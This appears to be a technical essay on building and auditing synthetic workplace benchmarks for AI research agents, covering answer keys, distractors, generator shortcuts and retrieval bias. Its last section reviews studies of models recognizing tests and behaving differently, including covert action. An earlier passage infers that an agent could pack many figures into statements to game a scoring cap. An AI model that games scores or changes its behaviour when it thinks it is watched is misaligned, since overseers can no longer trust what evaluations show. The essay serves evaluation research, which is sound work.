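The FDA published the final traceability rule in November 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* notes that the agency had carried out some of this law's requirements after the dates set by Congress. In August 2025, the FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* formally proposed moving the compliance date from January 20, 2026 to July 20, 2028. Congress then directed the agency not to enforce the rule before the later date. The FDA's web page on the rule, *FSMA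 Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, gives this history and adds that the agency intends to comply with that directive.

The position may change again. In October, Beach (2026) reported in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that the FDA was consulting on draft guidance that would reduce some firms' duties. A month later, Marler (2026) argued in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* that the next four weeks would determine whether anyone ever has to follow the rule.

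An agent that copies the old article now scores better against the answer key than one that checks the FDA's page. The difference in deadlines also affects the advice, because a supermarket that has until 2028 to comply can plan its spending differently from one that is already late.

Replacing "January 2026" with "July 2028" would help only until the next change. It could also penalize a careful report that explains that the FDA proposed the new date and Congress barred earlier enforcement. A more lasting fix is to add a date to the question, such as "as of October 2024", and have the agent search a saved copy of the web from that time. The date alone is not enough if the agent uses live search, because the results will include newer pages.

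Builders who want current answers can instead record when each public fact was last checked and which organization could change it, then recheck the facts before each round of testing. Deadlines, forecasts and product plans need this most. Some questions also go out of date. For example, one of DRBench's healthcare tasks asks which new customer-management products are "expected in 2025".

*DeepResearchEval* avoids stale answer keys by checking reports against the live web, so an agent that gives the 2028 date should get credit. But this standard changes over time, and the same report could earn a different score a year later. Comparing an old model with a new one therefore requires checking both models' reports again at the same time.

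## Drafting the supporting facts, the distractors and the answer key

Once a task has a research question, it needs facts that help to answer it. In *DRBench*, the generator receives the research question, details of the company and the persona, the public facts, and the private facts drafted so far. It returns three short question-and-answer pairs at a time. Each question should be one that "an expert data scientist" would need to answer in order to answer the research question, and its answer becomes a private supporting fact.

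The answer must be 5 to 12 words long and include quantitative data, such as a percentage, a dollar amount or a timeframe. The generator also writes a justification of up to 15 words. Annotators use the short question and the justification to choose among the drafts, then edit the ones they keep. All seven private facts the paper lists about Lee's Market contain numbers, but four exceed the word limit, usually because of a date or a second figure.

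### What short numerical facts test

This format makes scoring easier because a judge can decide fairly reliably whether a report contains "8%" and "$1.2M". DRBench attributes the small differences between judges to its short claims. The facts test whether an agent can find a figure and report it with the right date or condition. In the task on personalized marketing, one fact in the key is that 85% of transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024. An agent running on Llama-3.1-405B gave the 85% without the quarter and scored zero, while GPT-5 included the quarter and got the point.

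As a manager, John Doe would presumably also want to know why 15% of the high-risk suppliers don't comply, whether the company has already rejected a tracking system, and who would have to approve a new one. Company files often contain such reasons and decisions, but the prompt steers the generator away from them because they may not include a number.

The facts also don't change or conflict. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) criticizes DRBench for this, arguing that its emails and chats are containers for planted facts, so the main challenge is to retrieve facts from several sources. In a real company, an agent would often have to work out which of two figures is current.

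The printed prompt doesn't require the invented figures to be consistent, and some fit together badly. Lee's Market tracks 250 high-risk products, "affecting 30% of inventory". If that means 30% of the products it sells, the chain sells only about 833 products (250 / 0.3), while an ordinary supermarket sells many thousands. But the 30% might refer to the value of the stock. A reviewer can't look up which meaning is right, because the company exists only in these statements.

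### Distractors from other departments

The distractor prompt is almost a copy of the fact prompt. It has the same inputs and also calls for three pairs with quantitative answers, but the pairs must not help answer the research question. The prompt lists unrelated areas to use, such as human resources, facility costs, IT infrastructure, compliance and training. Its example for a research question about pricing is to ask about staff. There are about two distractors for each private fact. The traceability task has 7 distractors and 3 private facts, and a task about chatbots has 33 distractors and 16 private facts.

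Using the same format for both is sensible because an agent then can't recognize a distractor by its style, but it can often recognize one by its topic. For the chatbot task, DRBench plotted the planted pairs around the research question using an embedding model, which represents texts as points so that similar meanings lie close together. The supporting facts lie closer to the question than the distractors do. The paper presents this as evidence that the supporting facts are relevant. The plot also suggests that a simple similarity search could separate many of the facts from the distractors, although a two-dimensional plot of one task is weak evidence. A builder can test this by ranking all the planted statements by their similarity to the question. If the supporting facts fill the top places, the distractors are too easy to rule out.

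*The Era by Eon Benchmark* uses harder distractors in its databases. For each question, the program plants "near-miss" rows that meet every condition except one, and it varies which condition they fail. If a question asks for the number of undeleted failed jobs in one region, some near-miss rows are failed jobs in another region, and others are deleted failed jobs in the right region. An agent that skips any condition therefore gets the wrong count. The builders check this by running deliberately flawed programs, such as one that drops a condition. If a flawed program gets the exact answer, the builders plant new rows or replace the question.

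Sutradhar and colleagues add three kinds of distractors to a collection of workplace emails:

- routine messages, such as out-of-office replies;
- threads in which somebody makes a mistake and a later message corrects it;
- messages about a different project with a similar name, such as "Dashboard 2.0" beside "Reporting Dashboard".

They ran two agents with and without these emails on four datasets, using xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to answer and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to grade. For the stronger agent, the share of relevant emails it retrieved fell by 21 to 27 percentage points, but the quality of its answers fell by only 2 to 4 points. The other agent's answers got worse on three datasets and slightly better on the fourth. The results combine all three kinds of distractors, so they don't show whether the declines came from the misleading messages or from the extra mail crowding out the relevant messages.

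A near miss for Lee's Market might be the compliance rate of its low-risk suppliers, or the rate for high-risk suppliers a year earlier. But a good report could use the older figure to describe a trend, so a corrected mistake is a safer distractor. If one email gives the rate as 58% and the next explains that the sender misread the spreadsheet, no good report should present 58% as the true rate.

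### Computing answers from linked records

Era by Eon generates a company's records and calculates the answers from them, instead of inventing facts one at a time. A program starts with an industry, a company size, a business model, a list of applications and a random seed. It creates the employees, then the customers, and then the contacts, sales deals, support tickets and recorded calls. Later records refer to earlier ones, so each support ticket comes from a contact at an existing customer. Simulated versions of products such as Salesforce and Zendesk then show the parts of these records that the real products would hold.

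Each question is a code template paired with a calculation. For example, the template for questions about the number of open sales opportunities comes with code that counts them. The program fills in the names for a particular company and runs the calculation on its records, so nobody writes answers by hand. A new template works for all 83 of the benchmark's prepared companies.

Twelve of the templates are harder and usually require data from several systems. Answering one of them means finding the customer with the most valuable open deals and adding up the length of that customer's recorded calls. Two are about information the company doesn't have, such as a customer-satisfaction score, and the correct response is to say so.

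The builders use a different process for databases specific to one company. An author writes a list of business questions, and a language model designs tables that could answer them. Ordinary code then fills the tables, plants rows that match each question, adds the near misses and calculates the answers from the finished tables. It calculates the answers last because other rows may match by chance. If the program plants five matching rows and two more happen to match, the correct count is seven.

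Some questions have no single correct answer even with perfect data. If two customers tie for the most valuable open deals, the builders drop that question for that company. They also write definitions and tie-breaking rules into the harder questions, so an agent doesn't lose points for not knowing an unstated convention.

The paper argues correctly that an answer calculated from the data can't contradict the data, but the calculation may not match the question. If a template counted paused deals as open when its wording implied otherwise, the key would be wrong for every company with a paused deal, and recalculating it would never reveal the mistake. Someone has to compare the code with the question, but doing so once covers all 83 companies.

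This accuracy limits the kinds of questions the benchmark can include. Every question needs an answer that a program can calculate and compare, such as a number, a set of names, a ranking or the response that the information is missing. A program can calculate the median time to resolve a support ticket, but not what the company should do about slow tickets. Questions that depend on reading documents or other unstructured material are also harder to include. The benchmark's published model comparison left out 26 of 67 candidate questions because the agents couldn't access that material.

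### Writing the answers before the emails

Sutradhar and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, allow broader questions. Their WINSYN pipeline starts with a short account of a project, such as an engineering blog post by the payments company Stripe, and expands it in five steps:

1. The generator invents a company with 20 to 25 employees and divides the project into stages and tasks, each with dates, people and links to earlier tasks.
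2. For every task and working day, it writes a diary entry that records who did what, what held them up and how they solved it. The tested system never sees the diaries.
3. It writes questions and answers from the diaries. A model checks the claims in each answer against the entries, and the pipeline corrects or discards answers with unsupported claims.
4. It writes the emails from the same diaries. The finished answers are part of the prompt, and the emails may add details but must not change them.
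5. A model links each sentence of an answer to diary entries, and those entries to sentences in the emails.

The order of the steps makes it easier to get the answers right. If the generator wrote the emails first, it would have to search months of correspondence for each answer, which is the same task the benchmark sets for other systems. The diaries are shorter, and the pipeline tracks which entries belong to which task, so it can give the generator only the relevant ones.

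Locking the answers early creates a different risk, because a diary entry may contain a detail that never appears in the emails, so no agent could find it. A builder can use the links from the last step to look for answer sentences that the emails don't support and remove them.

The four datasets contain 100 questions of about a dozen fixed types. Some are narrow, such as who owns a dashboard rollout. Others are broader, such as what an employee should work on today or how the whole project is going. The answer to that last question has five sections and about 13 sentences. These questions are much closer to what people ask at work than a question about the number of open deals, but they are all answerable and all concern one project's history and current state.

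This method gives less certainty, because language models decide whether the answers are supported and a language model grades the responses. It is also unclear what a good response has to include. On questions about the status of the whole project, the two agents covered an average of 52% and 17% of the content of the stored answers, but scored 82% and 78% for factual accuracy. (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 generated the data, ran the agents and graded the results in this experiment.) The agents may have missed important events, or chosen different ones that a manager would find just as useful. Checking a stored answer against the diaries can show that it is true, but not that every good status report must contain the same points.

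### Recording the events behind the data

*SynthCorp*, from researchers at Google, also keeps a hidden record, but its answers are programs that anyone can rerun. It builds its data from business events, each of which changes several things at once. In the paper's small example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on the third day. That event adds a column to the sales table, saves a frozen copy of the old table and produces a memo about the new menu. The table and the memo agree because they come from the same event.

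To build a company, a language model proposes types of events, and a user reviews them. The model then translates each type into a program made from twelve permitted operations, such as creating a table, inserting rows or writing a document. A scheduler places the events on a calendar, and the system runs them in order, recording every operation in a log that the tested agents can't see.

Each benchmark question comes with an answer program, a database query. The generator keeps a question only if the evidence for its answer is visible to the tested agents and the query returns a result. Several language models then write their own queries for the question. If the results differ, some models defend the draft and others challenge it by citing events in the log, and a judge model decides which version to keep. This can continue for up to five rounds. A separate audit checks the query against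 the log, for example to make sure it doesn't read an abandoned copy of a table.

The log was useful for a question about a large coffee chain. Part of the question was how many loyalty members had Bronze status on August 21, 2026. The draft query counted 880 from the current membership table, but an event on August 26 had changed some members' status and overwritten the old values. The models that challenged the draft found this event in the log and switched to a table of past statuses, which gave the correct answer of 826. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 880 in all 12 of its runs. Without the log, the benchmark would have marked 880 as correct and penalized any agent that answered 826.

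This example also weakens SynthCorp's argument that agreement from language models confirms its answer key. After allowing for differences in format, Opus 5.5 agreed with the key on 94% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 90%. But the draft key and Opus 5.5 also agreed on 880. Language models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the event log.

Even a correct key can lead to wrong grades. When agents could access the files directly, 56% of Opus 5.5's failed runs and 61% of DeepSeek's contained the right numbers in a different format, for example with names where the key had ID numbers. Counting these answers as correct raised accuracy from 89% to 94% for Opus 5.5 and from 78% to 90% for DeepSeek. Builders who use computed keys should read a sample of the failures before attributing them to the models.

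SynthCorp draws on a wider range of evidence than Era by Eon's published comparison, since 80% of its 256 tasks combine database queries with information from documents or the data catalog. The answer still has to be a table, and the question has to define it precisely. One question allowed two ways of rounding sales tax, which gave totals that differed by 24 to 35 cents, so the system added a rounding rule to the question. Such rules make grading fair, but they also make the questions less like those of a manager who doesn't yet know what to ask for. The paper also leaves business decisions, such as how to optimize a marketing campaign, out of its simulation.

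### Why the key to an open question is never complete

None of these methods could produce a full answer key for the question of how Lee's Market should use the traceability rule, because parts of the answer, such as whether to advertise its food tracking to customers, are a matter of judgment. For the factual parts, Era by Eon's approach could count the compliant suppliers, WINSYN's could describe the state of a compliance project, and SynthCorp's could calculate how much food the company wasted after a policy change.

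DRBench's answer key for this task lists six facts and no recommendations to the company, although the question asks for advice. An agent could state all six facts and still give bad advice, or give good advice using only four. Recall therefore measures whether the agent gathered the facts the builders had in mind. The advice counts only toward the separate score for report quality.

Adding more facts would help, but it couldn't make the key complete, because an agent can always combine facts into new ones. In the personalization task, one planted fact is that 45% of online customers have used product recommendations, which increased average order value by 25%. GPT-5 multiplied the two figures and reported a possible increase of about 11% across all online customers. A manager could use this rough estimate, but it earned no credit because it wasn't in the key. Agents can also add useful comparisons,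 risks or objections, and no list could include them all.

DRBench acknowledges that deciding whether an unlisted statement is useful is subjective and hard to automate. It counts at most five more statements than there are supporting facts, which only leaves some room for unlisted ones.

This cap is much stricter for large tasks than for small ones. In the traceability task, 5 of the 11 statements the judge reads (45%) can be about something else without lowering recall. In the chatbot task, which has 19 facts, only 5 of the 24 statements (21%) can be. These figures assume one fact per statement. To make the cap equally strict for every task, a builder could make the number of extra places proportional to the number of facts.

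The cap also limits the number of statements but not their length. One of GPT-5's statements on the personalization task gives the number of loyalty members, their average spending and their total spending, each for two quarters. The judge accepted it as a match for the fact that Lee's Market has 1.2 million members. An agent could get around the cap by packing many figures into every statement, which a word limit would prevent. This is an inference from the scoring rules, and DRBench does not report it.

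Builders can also improve the key after testing. They can collect the unmatched statements from all the systems, have reviewers judge them without knowing which system wrote them, add the good ones to the key and rescore every report. Researchers who evaluate search engines have long used a similar method, called pooling. Revising the key this way makes it fairer to the systems that contributed statements, but a later system that produces good statements missing from the key would still score too low until the builders repeat the process.

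On small tasks, the cap doesn't even prevent an agent from copying every planted statement. The traceability task has only ten, so an agent that listed them all would find every private fact and stay below the limit of 11. Only the distractor score would show that it hadn't tried to select the relevant ones.

### A better distractor score

DRBench calculates "distractor avoidance" as 100% minus the percentage of distractors that the report contains, which rewards agents for finding little. In 2025, the GPT-5 agent stated 36.5% of the supporting facts and 6.8% of the distractors, while the GPT-4o-mini agent stated 11.9% and 4.2%. GPT-4o-mini therefore scored higher on distractor avoidance, even though GPT-5 selected better. GPT-5 was 5.4 times as likely to state a supporting fact as a distractor, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini.

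The ratio is a better guide than distractor avoidance, but it breaks down when the number of distractors is very small. An agent that finds a single fact and no distractors has an infinite ratio. Subtracting the distractor rate from the supporting-fact rate avoids this problem:

| Report | Supporting facts stated | Distractors stated | Distractor avoidance | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
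| GPT-5 | 36.5% | 6.8% | 93.2% | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.9% | 4.2% | 95.8% | 7.7 |
| Empty report | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Every fact and distractor, with no cap | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

An empty report gets a perfect score for distractor avoidance but a difference of zero. Copying everything also gives zero, and choosing statements at random gives zero on average. To score well, an agent has to find supporting facts and leave out distractors.

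Comparing the distractors with private facts alone would be fairer, because all the distractors are private and no model found any public facts. With a detailed planning step, GPT-5 stated 59.7% of the private facts and 8.3% of the distractors, a difference of about 51 points, while GPT-4o-mini stated 19.4% and 5.4%, a difference of about 14 points. The private-fact figures probably cover only five tasks, however.

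DRBench's overall score gives some protection against empty reports because it is a harmonic mean, which is zero if recall is zero. But distractor avoidance has little influence on the overall score. Avoidance ranges from 91.7% to 97.1% across the published results for the full benchmark, and a perfect 100% would raise GPT-5's overall score only from 63.8 to 64.6.

Changing the formula can't fix distractors that are too easy to reject. When agents state only 3% to 8% of them, subtracting that rate barely changes the ranking by recall. The difference would be more informative if the distractors were near misses or corrected mistakes, which an agent has to read carefully to reject. Builders should publish recall and the distractor rate beside the difference, so readers can see whether an agent scored poorly because it missed the facts or because it stated the distractors.

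## Writing the documents: shortcuts and realism

By this stage, each supporting fact or distractor is a single short statement, and the generator has to write a file around it. *DRBench* assigns every private statement to a format, such as a PDF, spreadsheet, slide deck, email thread or chat. The generator then writes the file in three steps. For a PDF, they are:

1. It outlines a report that the persona might write at work, with a title, a short introduction and conclusion, and a fixed number of section headings.
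2. It writes one paragraph of four or five sentences that works the planted statement into a section without copying it word for word.
3. It fills the other sections with paragraphs of three or four sentences on related subjects, such as past events or routine procedures, that don't help to answer the research question.

For emails and chats, the generator invents at least three users, writes a conversation in which the statement comes up, and then adds messages about other topics. The persona must send or receive every email, presumably because the agent searches that person's mailbox. Human annotators spot-check the finished files for coherence and contradictions.

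With this procedure, the builders always know which file holds each fact. But the generator writes the planted passages and the filler under different instructions, and any consistent difference between the two can reveal which passages were planted.

### How a prompt can mark the planted row

A shortcut is a regularity in the test material that lets a system score points without having the ability being tested. In DRBench's spreadsheet prompts, for example, the generator has to design a table that can include the planted statement as a row, write that row and add 5 to 10 others. The planted row must stand out by "having the largest value" and covering the most recent period.

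The finished table has 6 to 11 rows, so picking one at random finds the planted row between 9% (1/11) and 17% (1/6) of the time. If the generator follows the prompt, a program that picks the row with the largest value and the latest date finds it every time, without using the research question or the meaning of the columns.

This rule finds planted rows, but these may be irrelevant because DRBench hides distractors the same way. If the traceability task's three private facts and seven distractors were all in spreadsheets, the rule would find all ten, and 30% of its picks would be supporting facts. A row picked at random from each table would be a supporting fact only 3% to 5% of the time. The rule therefore narrows the search to the planted rows, and the agent only has to discard the distractors, many of which it can recognize by topic.

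All of this is inferred from the prompt. The generator may not have followed the instruction, and annotators may have edited the tables later, so a builder would have to check the finished files by recording where each planted value ranks in its table. In 20 eight-row tables, chance alone would make the planted value the largest in two or three, so if it is the largest in all 20, the tables still contain the shortcut.

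Agents scored poorly on DRBench in 2025, so the cue didn't make the benchmark easy for them. But they might have scored lower without it, and a model trained on files from a similar generator could learn the rule.

The instruction is meant to let a reader extract the fact from the finished table, but it also makes the company less believable, because supplier compliance, staff turnover and electricity costs could all reach record highs in the same quarter. A builder can instead identify the right row by its date and category, and let its value vary at random. The near-miss rows in *The Era by Eon Benchmark* serve the same purpose, since an agent has to check every condition to tell them from the right row.

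The PDF prompts contain a weaker cue, because planted paragraphs have four or five sentences and filler paragraphs have three or four. Suppose a PDF has five sections, one of them planted, and each paragraph is equally likely to have either of its two permitted lengths. Picking the longest paragraph, with ties broken at random, finds the planted one 69% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. The slide prompts avoid this problem by requiring five to eight bullet points on every slide, planted or not.

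### Baselines that expose shortcuts

Reading the prompts reveals only the shortcuts someone thinks to look for. A benchmark builder can find others by withholding something needed to solve the task properly and checking whether models still score well.

The simplest baseline is to test a model without the documents. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, has a model answer each question without the source fact and labels the ones it gets right. Claude Haiku 4.5 tries the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 the next level and Claude Opus 4.7 the third. The builders first capped the share of questions solvable this way at 25%, then raised the cap to 50%. The panel of models had judged more questions to be solvable without the source than humans did, so the builders thought the lower cap would discard useful questions.

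That may be reasonable for a test of wine knowledge, because knowing the answer is part of what it tests, but it isn't reasonable for a research benchmark. OenoBench also exempts its expert questions from the check on the assumption that they need the source, but running the check would show whether they do.

For DRBench, recall of the private facts should be close to zero without the files, because nobody can guess that an invented company cut its food waste by 8%. A higher score would mean that the question gives facts away or that the judge is too lenient. The questions are more likely to give away public facts. One says that electric cars have a 30% higher rate of control and display problems and that the industry average on a quality index is 266. Another repeats a McKinsey estimate that more than 50 million in-person medical visits could become virtual. If these figures are also in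 the answer key, an agent could earn credit by restating the question. Era by Eon searches for such questions automatically and releases no benchmark that contains one.

The next baseline replaces the agent with a simple rule, such as "largest and latest". Era by Eon runs several such rules, each written as a program, on every database question. One drops a condition, another reads a single table when the question needs two, and a third adds up all the rows instead of only the matching ones. These programs take almost no compute, but they can only expose shortcuts that their programmers thought of.

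The last baseline withholds the question. The best-known result of this kind comes from natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. It was right about 67% of the time on a widely used dataset, compared with about a third for guessing. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences had left patterns in them, such as using negative words for contradictions. A language model that writes thousands of passages from one prompt could easily leave stronger patterns.

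In a research benchmark, the equivalent test is to give the agent the files without the research question and have it list the most important facts. On a small task, an agent that could recognize planted statements by their style could list them all, including every private fact. If it recalls supporting facts and distractors equally well, the style marks planted statements in general. If it recalls a larger share of the supporting facts, something in the files also marks those facts as relevant.

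| Baseline | What the agent or program receives | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | Question, persona and company | The question contains the facts, the model already knows them, or the judge is too lenient |
| Simple rule | Files and a fixed rule | The generator marks the planted statements |
| No question | Files only | Planted statements stand out from the filler |

Builders should run these baselines before interpreting any model's score, and publish the baseline results alongside that score. An agent's 37% recall means much less if the same agent reaches 30% without knowing the question.

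### Search tools and machine-written text

Some regularities in generated text affect the search tool before the agent reads anything. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering, and concluded that synthetic tests may understate how hard the task is. One possible reason it gives is that the questions, documents and stored answers share more wording than they do in tests that people write.

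Keyword search favors documents whose mix of words resembles the query's, so it has no fixed preference for human or model-written text. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight collections and GPT-4 rewrite the queries, while keeping the meaning the same. They then tested four keyword methods, including the widely used BM25. The methods favored the human versions of the documents when people had written the queries, but tended to favor Llama 3's versions when GPT-4 had rewritten the queries. Llama 3 and GPT-4 are different models, but their wording was similar enough to produce this effect.

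This matters for synthetic companies because an agent writes its own search queries. In DRBench, a model writes both the queries and the files, so keyword search may work better than it would in a real company, where people write most of the files. The experiment doesn't show how much better, because it compared two versions of the same document and didn't measure success on a whole research task.

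Many newer systems use dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of texts instead of their words. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 such systems on 14 datasets containing human-written passages and machine-written versions of them. They measured how much of the top five results each kind of text occupied, giving more weight to higher positions:

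preference = (weighted share of human text) − (weighted share of machine text)

A negative number means the system favors machine text. Five of the systems were trained mainly on queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Their numbers were negative in all 70 combinations of system and dataset, ranging from −0.01 to −0.34, although the results on some of the smaller datasets weren't statistically significant. Results for the five general-purpose systems were mixed. For example, GTE favored machine text on 13 datasets, while BCE favored human text on 12.

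Training seems to cause much of this preference. The researchers took three systems that hadn't learned from relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO, a large collection of such labels. The paper calls the resulting shift toward machine text consistent, but its tables show that shift in 34 of the 42 combinations and the opposite shift in eight. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) found a similar effect with Contriever, one of the same systems. On a set of scientific claims, Contriever's ranking score for the top result was 27.7 for human text and 22.7 for machine text. A version trained on MS MARCO scored 24.0 and 31.0, which reversed the preference.

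The reason for the effect is less certain. The first group found that passages marked as relevant are more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages are also more predictable, so a system could learn to treat predictable text as a sign of relevance. But the correlation between predictability and ranking was only about 0.02 to 0.03 in size. Xion and Nejdl tested predictability differently and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance.

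If every document in a benchmark is machine-written, this preference can't favor one over another. It becomes a problem when a builder plants generated emails in a real archive, because the search tool may rank the planted ones higher. It could also affect DRBench, whose agent stores material from company files and web pages together and searches that store when it writes the report. If the search favors machine text, it would rank the invented company files above articles written by people, which might contribute to the zero recall of public facts. Nobody has tested this, and the effect would depend on which search system the agent uses, because general-purpose systems differ in this preference.

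A builder could test for the effect by having people rewrite a sample of the planted documents without changing the facts, then repeating the same searches. If the rewritten documents rank lower, part of the agents' success came from the machine's wording.

### What real workplace files contain

Even with every shortcut removed, the files would not resemble a real company's. Sutradhar and colleagues criticize DRBench because its facts never change or conflict. They contrast it with HERB, the Salesforce benchmark, in which documents have several versions and the fictional company sometimes reverses its decisions.

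This difference is probably deliberate, because DRBench's annotators check that the files contain no contradictions. An unplanned contradiction would make the answer key ambiguous. But real archives contain many contradictions, and removing them all also removes a common reason for careful research. A builder can instead plan the contradictions and record which statement replaced which, so the answer key stays clear.

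Sutradhar and colleagues see workplace data as more like a story than a collection of documents. A customer reports a bug by email, a support worker mentions it in a chat, and a developer opens a ticket, but nothing in the data links the three. On a larger scale, a chief executive sets a goal, departments start projects, a product launches, and people write reports about what went wrong. People also change their minds and give their reasons in later documents.

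They also describe features that have little to do with the sequence of events:

- **Statistics:** the lengths of messages, the time people take to reply and the variety of tones should match real communication.
- **Implied meaning:** "sounds good" in a reply to everyone can commit the sender and end the discussion, and an unanswered email can show that an idea went nowhere.
- **Missing records:** email threads survive but corridor conversations don't, so some decisions appear only through their consequences.
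- **Shared background:** colleagues use jargon and refer to past events without explaining them.

DRBench's procedure makes some of these features less likely. The generator puts a complete, dated figure in each planted passage, whereas an employee might write "same as last quarter" and assume the reader knows the number. It also creates a separate thread for each fact, so no file needs to depend on another. This makes the facts easy to score but removes much of the work of connecting them.

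The WINSYN pipeline reproduces only part of its own list. It concentrates on causes and consistency, covers only email, and does not explicitly model the statistics or the implied meanings. Planning a story also creates new errors. The generator sometimes mentioned events before they happened, so the builders had to add checks to remove these "future leaks". An agent could use such a leak as a shortcut, because an early plan that mentions the outcome removes the need to follow the project.

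Builders can also start from real material. For *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) took recurring themes and working relationships from the emails of Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. They generated 65 new messages from these themes, along with calendar events, contacts and to-do items. They based the subjects of their 206 tasks partly on what users had asked a prototype email assistant to do.

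The usage data is the more valuable contribution, because it is evidence that people want help with these tasks. The mailbox is less realistic, since an agent can read all 65 messages, whereas an office worker's mailbox may hold tens of thousands. Even so, the best of the eight model configurations passed only 33.5% of the tasks, so a small collection can still be hard when the agent has to act on what it finds.

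### What a realism score can prove

Files, like personas, can each look realistic while the collection does not, so Era by Eon measures realism across the whole collection. Its scorecard compares each generated company with reference figures in five areas, each scored from 0 to 100:

- **Single fields:** for example, urgent support tickets should be rare and a few sales deals should be very large.
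- **Related fields:** revenue should rise with the number of employees, but not in an exact line.
- **Time:** activity should follow working hours and increase at the end of a quarter, and effects should come after their causes.
- **Structure:** a few customers should account for a large share of the tickets and sales.
- **Text:** the vocabulary should grow as it does in human writing, and all the text in a record should concern the same issue.

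The builders also wrote a detector that searches every record for typical signs of synthetic data, such as customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, timestamps at equal intervals, and the same sentence in hundreds of records. The detector counts the records with at least one such sign, while the scorecard scores similarity to the reference figures.

They built both tools first and then improved the generator in several rounds, each time fixing the worst problems the tools found. The original generator's 23 companies had an average realism score of 61.8, and the detector flagged 55.2% of their records. After five rounds, the average was 97.0 and the detector flagged none. The lowest score for any company rose from 48.6 to 92.8.

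Some of the scorecard's checks were unfair to small companies. One required a large vocabulary from a company with only three support tickets. The builders corrected these checks and recalculated all the results with the final scorecard, including the original 61.8, so the improvement doesn't come from a change in the scoring. The tool also skips checks that need more data than a company has, and reports how many it ran.

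The result shows that the generator no longer makes the mistakes on the detector's list. This is useful because an agent could otherwise use those mistakes as shortcuts, and a flat distribution can make a question about the "largest" customer meaningless. But a count of zero doesn't show that the records are indistinguishable from real ones. The builders used the detector to decide what to fix, so they were almost certain to reach a low count if they kept working.

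Era by Eon has a partial safeguard, an automated test that also scores every change to the generator on a company whose random seed the builders never used during development. The test would catch a fix that worked only for the companies the builders had been looking at. It wouldn't catch a flaw that the scorecard doesn't measure, because it applies the same scorecard to the new company.

The score also depends on the reference figures. Most come from Eon's own operations or published statistics, and some are estimates. If a figure is wrong, matching it raises the score but makes the data less realistic. The rule that each record should concern one issue may also be unrealistic, since real customers often complain about two problems in the same ticket. The paper acknowledges that its text comes from templates, lacks the full variety and errors of human writing, and might not fool a stronger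 detector.

A detector that the generator's builders had never seen would provide better evidence. A separate team could train a classifier on real and generated records, or have experienced employees try to tell the two apart. Eon has real operational data, so it may be able to run this comparison internally even if it can't publish the records.

A builder also needs to know whether realism affects the results. To test this, they could have the same agents answer the same questions about companies from the old generator and the new one, recalculating the correct answers for each. If the agents' scores and ranking barely changed, raising the realism score from 61.8 to 97.0 would have mattered little for comparing models. Large changes would be a reason to pay more attention to the remaining differences from real data.

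### Models that recognize a test

Artificial material can also affect results if it leads a model to recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write that they generally expect models to recognize the usual safety tests. At OpenAI, they took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. The model showed signs of recognizing a test about as often as in normal use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

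*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory among the cues a model can use to recognize a test, with GSM8K as an example of a benchmark it might recall. Its main finding is that larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context. Reformatting a multiple-choice question as an email may therefore hide the test from a small model but not from a large one, which can detect that the situation is artificial.

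Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open-weight models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't show that they recognize tests, because the prompts may also differ in subject or style.

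Models rarely write that they are being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in their written reasoning less than 5% of the time in every condition. These rates could miss models that recognize a test without writing it down, and asking a model afterward doesn't solve the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't reveal what the model recognized while working.

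The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In the studies that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews, changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Adding or removing written reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but similar edits had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

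OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment tests. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave this awareness as one reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of this research concerns safety, where a model might behave better if it thinks someone is watching. There is much less evidence about research tasks. A model that recognized the style of DRBench's files might list every dated figure, because benchmarks tend to reward that, and spend less effort on advice for John Doe. Its recall could rise while its report became less useful to a manager. This is a guess, but a builder could look for this behavior in the reasoning of models that score well.

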